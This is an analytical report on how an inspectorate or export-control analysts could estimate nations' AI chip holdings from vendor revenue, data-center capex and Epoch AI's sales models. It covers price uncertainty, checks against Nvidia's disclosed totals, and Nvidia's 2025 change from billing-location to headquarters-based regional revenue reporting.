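# Checking Declared AI Chip Holdings Against Vendor Revenue and Data-Center Spending

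## How would company accounts reveal undeclared AI chips?

AI chips (also called accelerators), such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU, are processors built to train and run artificial intelligence models. Developers of the most capable models need thousands of these chips, and only a handful of companies design them. They are also expensive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000, or about $31,000 each. For these reasons, some researchers propose to control AI through its hardware. States would declare the AI chips they hold, and an agreement would limit the number.

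Such a limit is of little use unless the other parties can tell whether a declaration is complete. Company accounts offer one possible test. When the owner of a data center buys chips, the seller records revenue and the buyer records capital expenditure. An outsider can convert those sums into a number of chips and compare it with the number declared. If the accounts imply many more chips than were declared, some may have gone unreported.

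### The chips and the companies that trade them

AI chips differ widely in computing power, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's H100e value is the peak number of 8-bit operations it can perform each second, divided by the figure for one Nvidia H100. Google's TPUv7 is worth about 2.3 H100e, so a state that declared 100,000 of them would be declaring about 230,000 H100e. This measure puts sales and declarations on one scale, but it is based on specifications, and performance in use can differ. Vendors had delivered more than 15 million H100e worldwide by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

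Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the large majority of this capacity. Nvidia and AMD sell to outside customers, while Google and Amazon developed their chips chiefly for their own data centers. The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies: Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Smaller cloud companies, AI developers, universities and governments buy too. Many of these buyers never deal with the chip vendor because they buy servers from a maker such as Dell, Supermicro or Foxconn, which buys the chips and builds them in.

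Revenue is the money a company earns from sales over a period, before subtracting costs. Capital expenditure, or capex, is its spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and servers. Companies listed on a stock exchange publish both figures regularly and face penalties for misstating them. These accounts are attractive as evidence because a state that wanted to hide chips could falsify its own declaration but would not control a foreign vendor's accounts. This advantage is smaller for chips made domestically, because Huawei is less independent of the Chinese state than Nvidia is. A Chinese inspector might similarly doubt Nvidia's independence from the US government.

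### Why inspectors need more than a count

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a simple form of inspection in which countries report the data centers that house AI chips and keep a register of what is in them. Inspectors then visit and confirm that a random sample of the registered chips is there. These visits can expose false entries in the register, but not data centers that a country never reported, because inspectors would not know where to go. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem and distinguish between whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete.

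Searching for hidden data centers would help with large sites. Scher and colleagues consider a data center of 100,000 H100e hard to hide, given its size and power draw, and think intelligence services could probably find one of around 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect the search to be quite difficult. A state could therefore spread hidden chips over many small sites, and improvements in distributed training would let it use them together. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to looking for secret data centers. A sales total includes a chip wherever it ends up. In 2024, though, Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of the millions of existing chips, only public estimates that were often very uncertain.

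No agreement that caps chip stocks is in force, but Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty in 2025 that proposes detailed mechanisms for a cap. Each party would have 120 days to submit a register of every group of chips above 16 H100e, with locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. Parties would update the register at least every 90 days, and sales records would serve as a cross-check. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

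Events since then support them. Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that President Trump rejected a slowdown of AI development in September 2026, and that the executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might not be achievable. The two governments have instead made smaller agreements, neither of which limits hardware. In September they agreed on a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and in November they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

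The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) explains. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 allows case-by-case licences for somewhat older chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. One condition is that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the vendor ships for use in the United States. Unlike a cap on holdings, this condition limits shipments rather than the total number of chips held. The rules also don't require China to declare its chips, so analysts who want to know how many have reached China in violation of the rules must compare worldwide sales with the chips they can trace to permitted owners. Almost all the evidence about such comparisons comes from these export controls, and a treaty inspectorate would face the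 same difficulties.

### The chip balance

The comparison works like a stock ledger. An analyst takes the chips that a country held at the start of a period, adds the ones it acquired and subtracts the ones that left:

Expected holdings = opening stock + chips acquired − chips retired or passed on

Chips unaccounted for = expected holdings − declared holdings

Suppose a country reports its AI chip holdings at the end of a year, and an analyst has figures for all the other lines.

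| Line | H100e |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, 1 January | 400,000 |
| Chips acquired during the year | + 300,000 |
| Chips retired | − 20,000 |
| Chips sold abroad | − 30,000 |
| Expected holdings, 31 December | 650,000 |
| Declared holdings, 31 December | 600,000 |
| Chips unaccounted for | 50,000 |

The country has declared 50,000 H100e fewer than the ledger predicts. Concealment would produce this gap, but so would an error of the same size in any other line of the ledger, and real estimates have large errors. If the gap were negative, with more chips declared than predicted, the analyst would most likely have missed some purchases.

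For a country that knew how the ledger worked, an obvious way to hide chips would be to understate its opening stock, if that figure came from its own first declaration. Suppose the country held 450,000 H100e on 1 January but declared only 400,000, then left out the same 50,000 in December. Its December declaration would be 650,000, exactly what the ledger predicts, and the gap would be zero. The analyst can guard against this by estimating the opening stock from earlier sales. This is easier than it sounds because sales have grown so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of all computing power even if chips never wore out.

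A country could also hide chips by overstating how many it has retired. If it claimed to have scrapped 70,000 H100e but had scrapped only 20,000, expected holdings would fall to 600,000 and the gap would again disappear. Scher and colleagues' draft prevents this by counting broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. Epoch AI's estimates don't subtract retirements, because Epoch reasons that the effect on a fast-growing total is probably small. An analyst who used these estimates unadjusted would expect slightly too many chips, and an honest country would appear to have declared too few.

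### Where the figures come from

Analysts can estimate how many chips vendors sold from their revenue. If vendors earned $9 billion from chips for the invented country, at an average of $30,000 per H100e, they sold it 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's and AMD's sales in a similar way because chip companies do not consistently disclose how many units they ship. A company that designs chips for its own data centers does not record a sale to itself, so analysts need other evidence. For Google's TPU, Epoch AI uses Google's payments to its supplier, Broadcom.

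Worldwide revenue doesn't show where chips went, so the analyst needs the tables in which vendors split their revenue by region. In those tables, a vendor may assign a sale to the place where it sends the invoice or to the country of the customer's head office, even if the chips go somewhere else. If 50,000 of the 300,000 H100e went straight to a data center abroad, the invented country acquired only 250,000, which explains the whole gap without anyone having hidden chips.

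Capital expenditure (capex) helps to show who bought the chips. Suppose the country's large cloud companies report $12 billion of capex, and an estimated 60 percent of it, $7.2 billion, went on chips. The share has to be estimated because companies report chip spending together with spending on buildings, servers and networks. At $30,000 per H100e, these companies bought 240,000 H100e. Subtracting that from the 300,000 sold leaves a residual of 60,000 H100e without a known owner. A residual is weaker evidence of undeclared chips than a gap in the balance, because private companies, universities and ministries that don't publish capex figures may have bought all 60,000 and declared every one.

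Retirements and resales have no public source of comparable quality. For those lines the analyst depends largely on what the country reports.

### Missing, undisclosed and remotely used chips

Public debate about chips and China often conflates three different situations, and Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm, raises questions about all three. US authorities are investigating the firm over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China in violation of export rules. ABC News reports that Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that US policymakers are asking whether a Chinese businesswoman at the firm is an asset of the Chinese government.

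The chip balance is designed to detect physically missing chips, meaning chips that are no longer where the records place them, but the shortfall can appear in a country other than the one that holds them. Suppose traders in country B buy 50,000 H100e and smuggle them into country A. Recorded sales place those chips in B, so B comes up 50,000 short if it declares honestly. A's expected holdings never included them, so A can leave them out of its declaration and its ledger will still balance. Because a check on A alone would find nothing, the comparison has to cover every country through which chips might pass.

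Chips can also have an undisclosed owner. They sit in a declared building in country B, where inspectors can count them, but someone in country A controls the company named in the register. A balance drawn up by location shows no gap. If the agreement assigned chips to the owner's home country, A would hold more than it had declared, but vendor revenue would not reveal this because the vendor recorded a sale to a company in B. US export rules already take the buyer's ownership into account. May 2026 guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, applies a licence requirement to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo (BIS (2026)). Johnson writes that a further rule in November requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate direct and indirect ownership and control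 of their customers.

With remote access, a customer in country A rents computing power over a network, and the register correctly lists the chips' location and owner. The balance is zero whether the agreement counts chips by location or by owner, yet the customer can train a model much as if the chips were in its own building. For this reason, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates the computing power that developers use separately from what they own.

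The November rule extends export controls to remote access. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit width of those operations. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A breach would show up in cloud companies' customer lists and usage logs, but not in chip vendors' sales figures.

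## How many chips does a vendor's revenue represent?

Calculating the chip balance requires the number of chips acquired, but vendors mostly publish their sales in dollars. The fullest public attempt to convert those dollars into chips is the model behind Epoch AI's sales database, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains vendor by vendor. Nvidia is the easiest case because it sells the most AI chips and reports their revenue in the most detail, and because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has announced unit totals to compare with the model's results.

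### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

The calculation starts with revenue from Nvidia's data-center division, which sells its main AI chips but not its gaming or automotive ones. That revenue was $115.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, which ran from February 2024 to January 2025. Nvidia splits it into compute and networking, and the calculation leaves out networking, which covers the cables, switches and other parts that connect chips. Epoch AI puts compute at 80 to 85 percent of the division's revenue in recent years, although Epoch AI's own figures for fiscal 2025 give $102.3 billion, or 89 percent.

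Compute revenue still includes some software and fees from Nvidia's cloud service, which rents out computing power. These came to about $2 billion in 2024, so the model treats 95 to 99 percent of compute revenue as hardware. Leaving out the cloud fees misses few chips, because Nvidia runs the service mostly on hardware it has sold to other companies and rents back.

The analyst must then divide the hardware revenue among products, because Nvidia sells several chips at very different prices. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives reveal a good deal about product sales when they present quarterly results. In fiscal 2025 the main products were the H100 and its successor the H200, both from the Hopper generation; the H20, a much weaker Hopper chip designed for China to comply with US export rules; and the first chips of the next generation, Blackwell. China accounted for about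 13 percent of revenue, and Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the year's last quarter. The analyst subtracts both to get the revenue from H100s and H200s.

Dividing each amount by an average price gives the number of chips. The table shows the results for fiscal 2025, assuming that 97 percent of compute revenue is from hardware and using the midpoint of each of Epoch AI's price ranges.

| Product | Revenue | Average price | Chips |
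|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3 billion | $28,200 | 2.67 million |
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $12,200 | 1.06 million |
| Blackwell | $11.0 billion | $37,200 | 0.30 million |
| Total | $99.2 billion | | about 4.0 million |

This short version gives results close to those of the full model, which uses ranges instead of single numbers. The median estimates in Epoch AI's quarterly data add up to 2.67 million H100s and H200s and 0.96 million H20s for calendar 2024, which starts and ends about a month before the period used here.

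The product mix matters even more when the analyst converts chips into computing power. An H20 is worth only about 0.15 H100e, so the 1.06 million H20s in the table equal about 160,000 H100e. An analyst who knew only that China had bought $12.9 billion of Nvidia hardware, and divided that by the price of an H100, would get about 457,000 H100e. China would then wrongly appear to be missing almost 300,000 H100e.

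Converting fiscal quarters to calendar quarters adds a smaller error. Nvidia's quarters end a month after calendar quarters, so the database reassigns its sales to calendar quarters as if the rate of sales were constant within each fiscal quarter. This is slightly wrong because sales have usually been growing. An inspector comparing a declaration dated 31 December with these figures would have to allow for chips that Nvidia delivered around that date.

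### Why the price of a chip is uncertain

The average price is the weakest input. The calculation needs the compute revenue that Nvidia earned per chip it delivered, a number that Nvidia does not publish regularly. Epoch AI estimates it from press reports, analysts' figures and company statements, and arrives at these ranges:

| Chip | Period | Price range |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 2022–2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
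| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| H20 | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H20 | 2025 | $10,000–13,000 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | from late 2024 | $33,000–42,000 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | from mid-2025 | $38,000–49,000 |

Large customers negotiate discounts, so the price one buyer paid may be a poor guide to the average. In March 2024, CNBC reported that analysts generally estimated the price of an H100 at $25,000 to $40,000. Six months later, the Financial Times quoted the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis as saying Nvidia was selling H100s for $20,000 to $23,000 after recent price cuts. The mix of H100s and H200s is also unknown because Nvidia has never reported their sales separately. The H200 has more memory, which Epoch AI thinks could add about $4,000 to its price.

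Many reported prices are for whole servers. In one breakdown, an eight-chip H100 server costs about 38 percent more than the eight chips alone, because the buyer also pays for other processors, memory, networking and a chassis. Nvidia earns that extra money only when it sells the complete server. If Dell or Supermicro buys the chips and builds the server, the server maker records most of it. One 2023 article estimated that servers packaged by Nvidia brought in about 20 percent of its data-center revenue, so the average markup in Nvidia's accounts is probably well below 38 percent, but above zero. This is one reason Epoch AI sets its Hopper prices above the lowest reports.

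Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips in racks of 72, which SemiAnalysis prices at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip. The bank HSBC puts the price at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Part of that price is for networking equipment inside the rack, and Nvidia books that part as networking revenue, so dividing compute revenue by the full price per chip would undercount the chips. Epoch AI concludes that $35,000 to $40,000 of compute revenue per B200 is plausible, then widens the range by $2,000 at each end in what it calls a "somewhat unprincipled" adjustment.

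Epoch AI prices the B300, an upgrade of the B200 with more memory, at 10 to 20 percent above the B200. Apple reportedly paid more, $51,000 to $55,000 per chip for full racks, but those prices include networking, and Apple buys fewer chips than the largest cloud companies.

### Checking the model against Nvidia's own totals

In late 2025, Huang said that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips for $100 billion through October of that year, excluding sales to China, which is $25,000 per chip. Epoch AI's breakdown of Nvidia's compute revenue attributes about $126 billion to the same chips. At $25,000 each, that would be 5 million chips, which Huang is unlikely to have rounded down to 4 million. A price of $30,000 would give 4.2 million, which rounds to 4 million. Epoch AI's full model, in which prices vary by year, gives 4.3 million.

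Rounding in Huang's $100 billion may explain some of the $26 billion difference. Epoch AI also suggests that its figure may include money from servers and software, or from the L40, a cheaper data-center chip whose sales the model counts as zero. But one analyst forecast L40 sales of only $2 billion to $3 billion in 2023, so the L40 could not account for most of the difference. The model may also assign too little revenue to the older A100 or to Blackwell, although Nvidia's executives have been fairly specific about those chips' shares of revenue.

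The close match on the number of Hopper chips is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Epoch AI used Huang's figures in setting its prices. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 its staff found a coding error that had applied higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than they intended. Correcting it pushed the number of Hopper chips above Nvidia's disclosed figure. Staff then raised their price assumptions slightly, which brought the total almost back to where it had started. Using the best evidence available was reasonable, but it means the match can't serve as an independent test of the model.

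The model matches less well for Blackwell, which is a better test. Huang's figures imply that Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips outside China through October 2025. The model gives 2.54 million (1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s), which is about 15 percent too few. Each Blackwell chip contains two pieces of silicon, or dies, and Huang counted each die as a GPU, so his total was 6 million. Rounding does not explain the gap, because the model's figure corresponds to 5.1 million dies, which would have rounded to 5 million.

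Epoch AI offers several possible explanations. It may have credited Hopper with revenue that belonged to Blackwell, which would fit its slightly high Hopper count and low Blackwell count. Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper Blackwell versions, or relatively fewer of the expensive B300s, than Epoch AI assumed. The price estimates may also be too high. At the middle of Epoch AI's price ranges, its 2.54 million chips represent about $100 billion, or an average of $39,400 each. For the same revenue to cover 3 million chips, the average price would have to be about $33,400, near the bottom of the range for a B200 alone.

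Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, which implies a price of $25,000 to $32,000 at a gross margin of 75 to 80 percent. Epoch gives this method less weight than reported prices because nobody outside Nvidia knows the margin on this chip. Still, the Blackwell shortfall is some evidence that the lower prices deserve more weight than they have in the model.

The combined totals for the two generations are much closer, at 6.84 million chips in the model and 7 million in Nvidia's disclosures, a difference of 2 percent. Much of the error therefore cancels in a count of chips. Less of it cancels in a measure of computing power, because a Blackwell chip is considerably more powerful than a Hopper chip. A model with too many Hoppers and too few Blackwells will understate the total H100e.

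Both disclosures exclude China. Nvidia could legally sell special Chinese versions of its chips from late 2022 to April 2025, and for most of that period they made up about 15 percent of its sales. Huang's totals therefore can't be used to check how many chips Nvidia sold to China, the country whose holdings have attracted the most suspicion. For the H20, the main corroboration is a Reuters report that analysts put 2024 shipments at about 1 million chips and over $12 billion, which agrees well with the model. But the analysts probably started from much the same revenue and prices, so the agreement is only weak evidence that those prices are right.

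The disclosures also go out of date quickly. Nvidia has started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recognized no revenue from it by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026, according to Epoch AI. Once Nvidia recognizes Rubin revenue, analysts will have to estimate Rubin's price and its share of sales, and they won't be able to check the result until Nvidia discloses another total.

### Counting chips from other companies

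AMD, Nvidia's closest competitor in selling AI chips to outside customers, reports those sales together with sales of its ordinary server processors. The combined segment had $12.6 billion in revenue in 2024. AMD said that its Instinct AI chips brought in more than $5 billion of this, and that one Instinct series passed $1 billion in the second quarter. Epoch AI bases its quarterly estimates on those two statements.

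Epoch AI has less information for 2025. For the second quarter, for example, it assumes that AI chips made up 25 to 40 percent of the segment's revenue, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. The high estimate is about 60 percent above the low one. Chip prices are also uncertain, at $10,000 to $15,000 for the MI300X, AMD's main AI chip of 2024, and up to $30,000 for a 2025 model.

For **Google**'s TPU, the count starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which completes the chip's design and arranges its manufacture. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors in fiscal 2024. Its executives said roughly 65 to 70 percent of that, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion, came from custom AI chips and the rest from networking. Meta, the other main customer, disclosed payments of about $987 million to Broadcom because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. Subtracting those payments leaves $7 billion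 to $7.5 billion from Google.

No price list exists for the TPU, so Epoch AI calculates a price by adding Broadcom's estimated profit to the cost of the chip's silicon, memory, packaging and other parts. If Broadcom keeps a gross margin of 60 percent, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. For the TPUv7, the method gives a price of $9,800 to $14,700, with a median of $12,000. Outside estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000.

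The mix of TPU versions adds more error to estimates of Google's computing capacity than total spending does. In January 2026, after consulting experts, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about Broadcom's margins and about when Broadcom switched from one TPU version to the next. The revision raised its estimates of the number of TPUs by 5 percent, their total cost by 3 percent, and their computing power by 36 percent.

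Broadcom's revenue has also become harder to divide among customers. According to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*, its AI semiconductor revenue reached $16.7 billion in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, more than in all of fiscal 2024. The company is now increasing shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, so subtracting one small customer's share from the total no longer gives Google's.

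SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic committed to more than a million TPUs, buying about 400,000 outright and renting about 600,000 through Google's cloud. An analyst who assumed Google owned every TPU would assign those 400,000 to the wrong owner. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in one quarter.

**Amazon**'s Trainium chips are harder to count from revenue because Amazon rents them to customers, and its rental revenue depends on prices and usage, not on how many chips it acquired. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) instead uses satellite images and company statements about two large data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic. It estimates that the two sites held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, assumes that this was about half of all Trainium2s, and arrives at a total of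 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 million to 3 million.

In February 2026, Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million chips. The estimate was about 1.8 times too high, and the true figure was well outside its range. The error seems to have come mainly from the assumption about the two sites' share of the total, for which there was little direct evidence. Epoch AI adopted Amazon's figure the following month. Any estimate that has not been checked against a disclosure could also be wrong by more than its range suggests.

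Even Amazon's statement is ambiguous and incomplete. The company said the chips had "landed", which could mean that they had arrived or that they were running, and it gave no figure for its older chips or for the new Trainium3. Epoch AI estimates 2024 production of the older chips at 200,000 to 1 million and leaves out Trainium3 for lack of evidence.

**Huawei** matters most for counting China's chips, but has the poorest evidence. Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei's Ascend chips and combines figures from outside analysts, who disagree. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 chips, most of them the newer 910C model. The brokerage Bernstein expected 700,000, split evenly between the 910C and the older 910B, while the US Commerce Department gave only 200,000. Epoch AI suspects that the department counted only chips made entirely within China, since Huawei had also relied on silicon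 from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Epoch AI's own estimate is 800,000 chips, which it converts to 530,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 450,000 to 620,000.

The underlying estimates differ by more than that interval suggests. If the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips were Huawei's full output for the year, that output would be only about 150,000 H100e even if every chip were a 910C. Epoch AI warns in its data that the intervals for Huawei's unit counts should not be taken "too literally". The error is minor in a worldwide total, because Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). But a total for China alone could be too low or too high by several hundred thousand H100e.

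**Cambricon**, a smaller Chinese chip designer, publishes unit sales, which makes its chips much easier to count. Its annual report lists 117,436 chips sold in 2025 across all products. Some were small, cheap chips for devices outside data centers. Epoch AI estimates that these sold for about 471 yuan each in 2024, and divides their 2025 revenue of 3.39 million yuan by that price to get roughly 7,200 chips. The remaining 110,000 or so are Cambricon's main AI chip, the Siyuan 590.

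The price of the small chips is a guess, but even a large error would change the result by only a few percent. The chip's performance is a bigger source of uncertainty because public specifications vary. At Epoch AI's central estimate of 0.26 H100e per chip, the year's sales come to about 29,000 H100e.

The six companies therefore offer an inspector very different starting points:

| Designer | Sale to an outside customer? | Figure from which the count starts | Main weakness |
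|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Yes | Quarterly compute revenue | Prices and product mix |
| AMD | Yes | Revenue combined with server processors | AI chips' share of revenue |
| Google | Few until 2026 | Broadcom's AI chip revenue | Google's share and the mix of versions |
| Amazon | No | Company statement of chips "landed" | No regular figures; older and newest chips missing |
| Huawei | Yes, but no usable sales figure | Outside analysts' estimates | Analysts disagree widely |
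| Cambricon | Yes | Units sold, from its annual report | Computing power per chip |

The same revenue also represents different amounts of computing power at different companies. The table below shows Epoch AI's typical price or cost for several chips, divided by their computing power. For the TPU and Trainium, the price used is what Google or Amazon pays to obtain the chip, which includes no profit for the company that designed it.

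| Chip | Price or cost | H100e per chip | Cost per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100/H200 (2024) | $28,200 | 1 | $28,200 |
| Nvidia H20 (2024) | $12,200 | 0.15 | $81,000 |
| AMD MI300X | $12,500 | 1.3 | $9,500 |
| Google TPUv7 | $12,000 | 2.3 | $5,200 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $6,000 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 (2025) | $8,500 | 0.26 | $33,000 |

A billion dollars spent on H100s in 2024 bought about 35,000 H100e, while the same amount spent on TPUv7s buys about 190,000. A check that applied one average price to all AI chip spending could be wrong by a factor of five for a company or country that relied on a single type of chip. The inspector can't learn much about a buyer's capacity from its spending without knowing which chips it chose. Estimates of who owns the world's chips are also based on spending.

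### The world total and its margin of error

The latest total in Epoch AI's published method is about 20 million H100e sold by the six designers combined, more than 10 million of them in 2025. Sales in 2026 have since made that total out of date. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, 2026 would add more than 25 million H100e, bringing the total to more than 40 million by the end of the year.

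Epoch AI says that most of its 90 percent intervals, which cover individual chips in individual quarters, extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central estimate. Applying that factor to the total of 20 million would give a range of about 13 million to 30 million. That is probably too wide, because an overestimate for one chip can offset an underestimate for another, and because Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the total, have tighter intervals. For example, Epoch AI estimates 791,000 H100s and H200s for the third quarter of 2024, with an interval from 676,000 (15 percent lower) to 930,000 (18 percent higher).

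But adding more quarters doesn't necessarily shrink the error. If Epoch AI overestimates a chip's price by 10 percent, it will undercount that chip every quarter, and the missing units will add up. The Blackwell shortfall may be an error of this kind. A 10 percent error in a total of 20 million H100e is 2 million H100e, 20 times the size of the 100,000-H100e data center that Scher and colleagues consider hard to hide from intelligence services.

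The total also omits some chips. Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, most of them probably far weaker than an H100. Microsoft has its Maia chip, Intel sells one called Gaudi, and start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq sell others. Epoch AI thinks that all of these together probably make up less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, partly because a company with sales as large as AMD's would attract more attention. That reasoning is persuasive for companies that want customers and investors, but less so for a state that was making chips for its own use and had reason to keep them secret.

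## What does "revenue by region" measure?

Nvidia's accounts include a short table that divides revenue among the United States, Taiwan, China and everywhere else, which is the closest they come to a count of chips by country. The table assigns revenue by the addresses of customers' offices, so it doesn't show where the chips went. In 2025 Nvidia changed which office it uses, which shifted billions of dollars of revenue from one country to another in the table without any change in chip shipments.

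### Five places for one sale

A vendor could assign a sale to any of five places. The first is the location of the seller's legal entity, the company within the vendor's group that signs the contract and books the revenue, which may be a foreign subsidiary. The billing location is where the vendor sends the invoice. The customer's headquarters may be somewhere other than where the invoice or the goods go. The ship-to location is where the vendor delivers the goods, often a factory that builds servers. The installation site is the data center where the chips run.

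Two hypothetical sales show how much these places can differ. In each, an American vendor sells 10,000 H100s at $30,000 per chip, so each sale is worth $300 million.

In the first case, a US cloud company orders the chips and has the invoice sent to its purchasing office in Singapore. The vendor delivers the chips to a factory in Taiwan, where a Taiwanese firm builds them into servers. The cloud company installs the servers in Texas.

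In the second case, a US server maker buys the chips and receives them at its factory in California. It sells the finished servers to a firm in Singapore, which installs them in Malaysia and rents the computing power to a Chinese company.

| Basis | Cloud company's purchase | Server maker's purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's legal entity | United States | United States |
| Billing location | Singapore | United States |
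| Customer's headquarters | United States | United States |
| Ship-to location | Taiwan | United States |
| Installation site | United States | Malaysia |

On a headquarters basis, the vendor would report the whole $600 million under the United States. An inspector who assumed the chips were installed where the revenue was reported would expect 20,000 H100e in the United States and none in Malaysia. If both countries declared honestly, the United States would appear to be hiding 10,000 H100e, and Malaysia would declare 10,000 that the revenue figures didn't account for.

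Using billing locations would mislead the inspector in a different way. Singapore would appear to be hiding 10,000 H100e that never entered the country. The United States would pass the check only by coincidence, because the inspector would expect the server maker's 10,000 chips and find the cloud company's instead.

The headquarters basis gives the right country for the cloud company's chips only because that company built at home. If it had built in Ireland, the entry would be the same, but it would be wrong. None of the five places is in China, although a Chinese company uses half of the chips through remote access. Even a perfect record of installation sites would not show that use.

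The ship-to location may be only a chip's first stop. In its report for the quarter ending in July 2026, Nvidia (2026) says that its US licences to sell H200s to China require the chips to pass an inspection in the United States before they go to the customer. A record of first deliveries could therefore list chips bound for China as delivered to the United States.

### How Nvidia changed its rule

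Nvidia has used two of these bases for its regional table. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025), the report for the quarter ending in April 2025, contains the older rule: "Revenue by geographic area is based upon the billing location of the customer." In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia replaced this with: "Revenue by geographic area is based upon the location of the customers' headquarters."

Nvidia switched to using customer headquarters in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in October 2025, according to a footnote. It says headquarters give "a better representation of the geographic profile of our revenue". Under both the old and new methods, Nvidia warns that the end customer and the shipping location may be somewhere else. By July 2026 it had clarified the wording to "the headquarters of direct customers", meaning those that buy from Nvidia itself, such as distributors, server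 makers or cloud companies that place their own orders.

In November 2025, the commentator kakashiii111 wrote in *Random Memories from When Nvidia and Singapore Were in a Relationship* that Nvidia had changed its method of reporting revenue by region for the second time in under a year. According to an earlier post in the same collection, the first change came in February 2025, when Nvidia renamed the table from "Revenue" to "Geographic Revenue Based Upon Customer Billing Location".

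Nvidia was already using this method before it changed the heading. Its reports for the quarters ending October 2023 and July 2024, both reproduced on CapEdge, assigned revenue by "the billing location of the customer", and the table in the July 2024 report still had the plain heading. The rule therefore changed only once in that period, in the October 2025 quarter. The new heading was arguably an improvement, since a reader could miss the rule under the old one.

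Nvidia's explanation of the real change has since been challenged. Jensen Huang had stepped down as chief executive by mid-November 2026, according to footnoted*'s *Nvidia breaks its cycle…* (2026). He told a Senate hearing on 3 December that the new presentation was meant to show investors where the chips ultimately went, according to EconoTimes' *Former SEC Lawyer Challenges Huang Over Nvidia's Singapore Filing* (2026). John Reed Stark, a former lawyer at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), replied that a customer's headquarters cannot show where a chip ended up. He added that the rules allow companies to classify revenue this way.

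Stark is right on the first point, and Nvidia's warning about shipping locations supports him. A table of revenue by customer headquarters can still be a better guide to who is buying, and the footnote's phrase about a "geographic profile" could reasonably mean that. Two senators have asked Nvidia to explain the change in writing by 14 December.

### How much money the change moved

Nvidia restated earlier periods when it adopted the new rule, so figures for the same sales are available on both bases. The table compares, in billions of dollars, Nvidia's original figures for the quarter ending in July 2025 with the restated figures it published a year later.

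| Region | Billing location | Headquarters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.5 | 32.9 | +9.4 |
| Taiwan | 8.5 | 8.9 | +0.4 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 2.8 | 4.0 | +1.2 |
| Singapore and all others | 12.0 | 1.0 | −11.0 |
| Total | 46.7 | 46.7 | 0 |

Singapore accounted for $10.2 billion of the $12.0 billion in the last row and has no line of its own in the new table. Whether those sales included chips for China is a separate dispute. At least $11.0 billion, or 24 percent of the quarter's revenue, changed region, and the true amount may be larger because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. If a Taiwanese company had received $500 million of invoices in China, and a Chinese company the same amount in Taiwan, neither region's total would have changed.

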